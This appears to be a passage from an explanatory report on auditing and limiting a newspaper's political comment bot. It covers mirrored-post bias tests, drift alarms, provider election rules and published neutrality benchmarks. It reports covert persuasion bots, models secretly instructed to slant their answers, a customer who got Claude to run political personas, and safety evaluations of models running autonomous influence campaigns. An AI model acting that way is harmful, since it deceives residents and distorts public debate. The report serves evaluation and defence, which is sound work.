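With only 50 pairs and the same percentages, the range would run from −7 to +31 points. It would include zero, but the newspaper could not conclude that the bot was balanced, because a test this small could miss a large slant. A better rule is to set the largest acceptable difference beforehand, say 5 points, and release the bot only if the whole range lies between −5 and +5. Even a bot with no slant would need about 700 pairs to pass.

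The calculation also assumes that the replies are independent. Five replies to the same comment tend to resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than replies to five different comments. In their audit of Grok's "Explain this post" feature, Tsirtsis and colleagues used 1,170 claims about only 78 posts. Treating the claims as independent would have given the 24-point difference in support a margin of about 6 points. Their statistical model, which allowed for similarity between claims about the same post, gave a margin of about 15 points.

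A language model can do the rating cheaply, but RAND warns that existing methods of this kind are biased and can differ from expert judgement. The newspaper should therefore have people from both sides of the dispute check a sample of the ratings. The Grok audit does not establish how large a slant must be to change anyone's opinion.

### Finding the instruction responsible

If the bot fails, the cause may be the model or the newspaper's own instructions. The newspaper can remove one instruction at a time and run the same comments again. With four instructions, this means five versions of the bot and 2,000 replies to the 400 comments. If, for example, the difference falls from 12 points to 2 when the newspaper removes "Be positive about local projects", that instruction is probably the cause, provided the drop is larger than chance would produce.

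The best evidence for this method is the Grok audit, which traced most of the slant on one topic to a single guideline. But removing instructions one at a time fails if two instructions each produce the slant on their own, because removing either one changes nothing. The newspaper would then have to remove them in pairs, or start with none and add them back. If the slant remains without any instructions, it probably comes from the model, and the newspaper can add an instruction to counter it or try another model.

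### Testing groups

A newspaper that runs several agents also has to check whether they mislead one another. De Marzo and colleagues found that a group of agents can settle on an opinion that its members would not choose if they started evenly split. They tested for this by starting groups of 50 agents from seven different splits of opinion and running each set-up 25 times. If the final majority depends on the starting split, the group is vulnerable.

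An operator with a single bot can run a simpler version of this test. De Marzo and colleagues predicted how groups would behave from how often one agent chose each option when it saw majorities of different sizes. The newspaper can show its bot the same question under invented threads in which 10, 50 or 90 per cent of residents favour the pool. A bot that always sides with the majority in the thread will reinforce whichever camp comments first.

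An operator needs a separate test for attacks, in which some agents never change their answer and later leave. In one experiment, 35 such agents permanently changed the majority answer among 50 ordinary ones. These simplified experiments show that a problem is possible, but they don't measure how often it would occur on a newspaper's website.

### Limits to build into the bot

To avoid deceiving people about who is speaking, the bot's profile should name the newspaper and give an editor's contact details, and the bot should have no human name, photograph or life story. Saying that it is a bot may do little to reduce a useful bot's effectiveness, as disclosure made no significant difference to ArgumentBot's results. There is less evidence on naming the operator, because the main experiments on labels varied what people knew about the AI or its instructions, but not whether they knew who ran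 it.

The bot should not build profiles of residents in order to persuade them. This protects their privacy and removes a source of bias, because a single sentence about the user's politics reversed the measured slant of several models. Even an operator who wanted to persuade residents would lose little, since personal information barely increased persuasion in the largest survey experiments or on r/ChangeMyView.

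Limiting how often the bot posts keeps one account from appearing to speak for the whole town. The newspaper might allow it one reply per thread, with more if a resident tags it, and cap its replies per day. The evidence for such limits is indirect. In the simulated attack on a polarised network, manipulators did less damage once they no longer dominated the conversation, which suggests that an account's share of the posts matters. ArgumentBot's badly timed contributions may also explain why people felt less well represented. Neither experiment shows how many replies to allow, so the newspaper would have to start with a low limit and adjust it.

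Finally, the profile should state a purpose, such as "summarises arguments and answers factual questions, but does not recommend a position", so that residents and auditors can check the bot's replies against it. Disclosing its intent made a persuasive chatbot less influential, but that does not matter for a bot that is not meant to persuade.

### Checks after release

Auditors can investigate a bot only if the operator keeps usable records. Each entry should include the bot's reply, the thread it received, its instructions at the time, and the versions of the model and the scaffolding. The comments released from the Zurich experiment did not include the bot's version, which limited what outsiders could learn from them. But full logs contain residents' political opinions, so the newspaper should restrict access and set a date for deletion.

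A bot can change even if its operator does nothing, because the provider may update the model. Kröger and Barkett tested an alarm that needs only the bot's answers:

1. Ask a fixed set of open-ended questions several times and store the answers.
2. Ask the same questions again later.
3. Convert every answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and measure how similar the two batches are on average.
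4. Shuffle the old and new answers to each question at random, many times, and count how often the shuffled batches differ as much as the real ones.

If this happens in fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles, the test flags a change. In one experiment, Kröger and Barkett secretly instructed models to let a conspiracy theory influence their answers without mentioning it, then asked them only general political questions. For each of three models, the test detected at least 61 of 62 such changes and wrongly flagged at most one of 38 unchanged pairs.

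The alarm does not show which way the answers moved, and even a typing error in the instructions can set it off. At the 5 per cent threshold, a newspaper that checked 20 topics after each update should expect about one false alarm each time. An alarm is therefore a reason to repeat the mirrored-post test but not enough evidence to announce that the bot is biased. Kröger and Barkett changed only the instructions, so the test's accuracy on updates to the model itself is unknown.

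Residents may notice problems that none of these tests cover, such as a false statement about a neighbour. Every reply should link to a form that reaches a named editor, who can correct or delete the reply. Complaints are more likely to reveal errors than slants. Users quickly spotted Grok's off-topic replies about South Africa, but hardly noticed the assistant's secret slant in the eight-week trial.

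The newspaper should also decide in advance when to switch the bot off, because it will be tempted to make excuses once the bot is popular. Reasonable conditions include a failed mirrored-post test, an unapproved change to the instructions, and a period when no editor is available to handle complaints. These are matters of judgement, and no experiment supports a particular threshold. Some evidence supports acting early, since part of a chatbot's influence can last at least a month after the conversation.

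### Rules and safety tests from model providers

Most operators rent their model from a provider whose rules they must accept. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), customers may not use Claude to run deceptive political campaigns or create fake content meant to influence political debate. OpenAI's rules also affect honest campaigners. Bernard's *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) reports that the company prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. If the town held a referendum on the pool, a campaign's bot might break that rule even if it were clearly labelled. Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI.

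Providers enforce their rules by training models to refuse, scanning for suspicious use and investigating accounts. In Anthropic's simulated conversations with people planning influence operations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 94 per cent of the time. A persistent customer may still get help, as did the business that used Claude to run more than 100 political personas.

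Anthropic also tests whether a model could run a campaign by itself. It gives the model tools for a simulated social platform and the goal of either discouraging people from voting or inflaming divisions in society. It scores the model on 70 criteria, such as posting at realistic times and revising content that gets little engagement. A version of Claude Sonnet 5 with reduced safety training met 51 per cent of the criteria in the voting scenario and 43 per cent in the division scenario. The fully trained models refused almost immediately.

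These refusals do not affect anyone who runs an open-weight model. The test may also be a poor measure of success with real people. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 called the latest result inconclusive, because the test no longer seems hard enough and its targets are simulated.

### Published tests of even-handedness

Providers also publish tests for political bias, which an operator might use to choose a model. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as asking for a persuasive essay for each party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers in each pair were similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), GPT-5 (89) and Llama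 4 Maverick (66). In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95 and 96 per cent for two newer Claude models.

One of Anthropic's models graded the others, which is an obvious objection to the test, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the answers too. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise. But this agreement doesn't show that the grades were accurate, because two models can make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

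For an operator, the test's set-up is a bigger problem than its grader. Anthropic tested its models with the instructions it uses on its own website, which can noticeably affect the score. A bot run through the developer interface has its operator's instructions instead, and Anthropic allows operators to give Claude their own political perspective. The newspaper therefore cannot assume that its bot would score 95 per cent. It can copy Anthropic's published wording on even-handedness, as the company recommends, and rerun the public test. That test covers mainly American politics and single answers, so it would not replace testing with mirrored comments about the pool.

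OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with five versions of a question on each of about 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias, including presenting political opinions as the model's own and amplifying the user's slant. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors, which included GPT-4o (0.107) and o3 (0.138).

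The models stayed close to neutral on calm questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones. Strongly worded liberal questions had the largest effect. This matters for a social bot because comments in a heated thread resemble the charged questions more than the calm ones.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, computer code and every other subject. If only one response in 1,000 concerned politics, up to 10 per cent of the political responses could show signs of bias.

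### What counts as neutral?

Human ratings of ordinary answers can differ greatly from automated test results. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which more than 10,000 people in the United States judged the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, they saw nearly all the models as leaning left. This is compatible with Anthropic's high scores, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean one way when someone asks it a question.

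The disagreement is partly about what neutrality means. It could mean giving both sides equal help, getting equal approval from both, expressing no opinion, or following the evidence. A bot can satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a model that always mentions both sides' arguments but always picks the left-wing policy when asked to choose. This model would pass a test that only checked for opposing arguments.

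Anthropic and OpenAI both mark a model down for refusing to discuss a political topic. Bernard questions this, since a model that refuses to discuss a topic with anyone is not obviously favouring a side. But refusals can be partisan if the model helps with one side's essay and not the other's. The newspaper can check this by counting refusals separately for each side in the mirrored-post test.

Governments and companies also have interests in the answer. In July 2025, a US executive order sought to keep "woke" AI systems out of government, but Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it was unclear how companies could comply. Fortune (2025) places Anthropic's decision to publish its test in the context of that campaign. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* accepts that chatbots have historically leaned liberal, but warns that making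 them more conservative to please officials would also undermine trust.

No single definition works for every question. A bot that gave equal support to both sides on whether vaccines work would be making a mistake, because one side is wrong. Equal approval depends on whose approval the operator measures, and a bot could win it by flattering everyone. The newspaper could sensibly require accuracy on factual questions, such as what the pool would cost, and equal depth and respect on questions of value, such as whether it is worth the money. Some questions fall between the two, and residents will disagree about which kind they are. The newspaper should therefore publish its policy and its test comments so critics can challenge the choices behind a score.

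### Research without covert trials

Researchers sometimes need to know how a bot would affect people before anyone releases it. The Zurich team considered disclosure unfeasible, but researchers can learn much of the same from several alternatives to a covert trial.

Archived threads, like the old posts in the Grok audit, are enough to study what a bot writes. Researchers can test hundreds of versions this way without posting anything. These tests can reveal a slant but not its effect on opinion.

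An operator can also study real people's reactions on a synthetic platform, an imitation social network where volunteers read and answer bots. This avoids exposing an actual community to the bots. The five-day experiment on reporting suspicious accounts worked this way. However, participants do not have their usual friends or reputations there, so they may care less about the outcome.

People can also consent to a study without knowing its exact subject, as they did in the eight-week trial of a slanted assistant. That trial's largest effect came from an openly persuasive conversation, which suggests that participants' awareness does not necessarily ruin an experiment. Researchers who withhold the subject should reveal it afterwards and correct any false claims.

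A trial in a real community also needs the community's agreement. Researchers could ask the moderators, announce the study, let members opt out, and randomly assign labelled bots to some threads and not others. They could survey readers as well as posters. Those who agree may be more trusting than those who refuse, so the results might not apply to everyone. Covert trials have a selection problem too. The Zurich bots, for example, could reach only people who had already asked to hear the other side.
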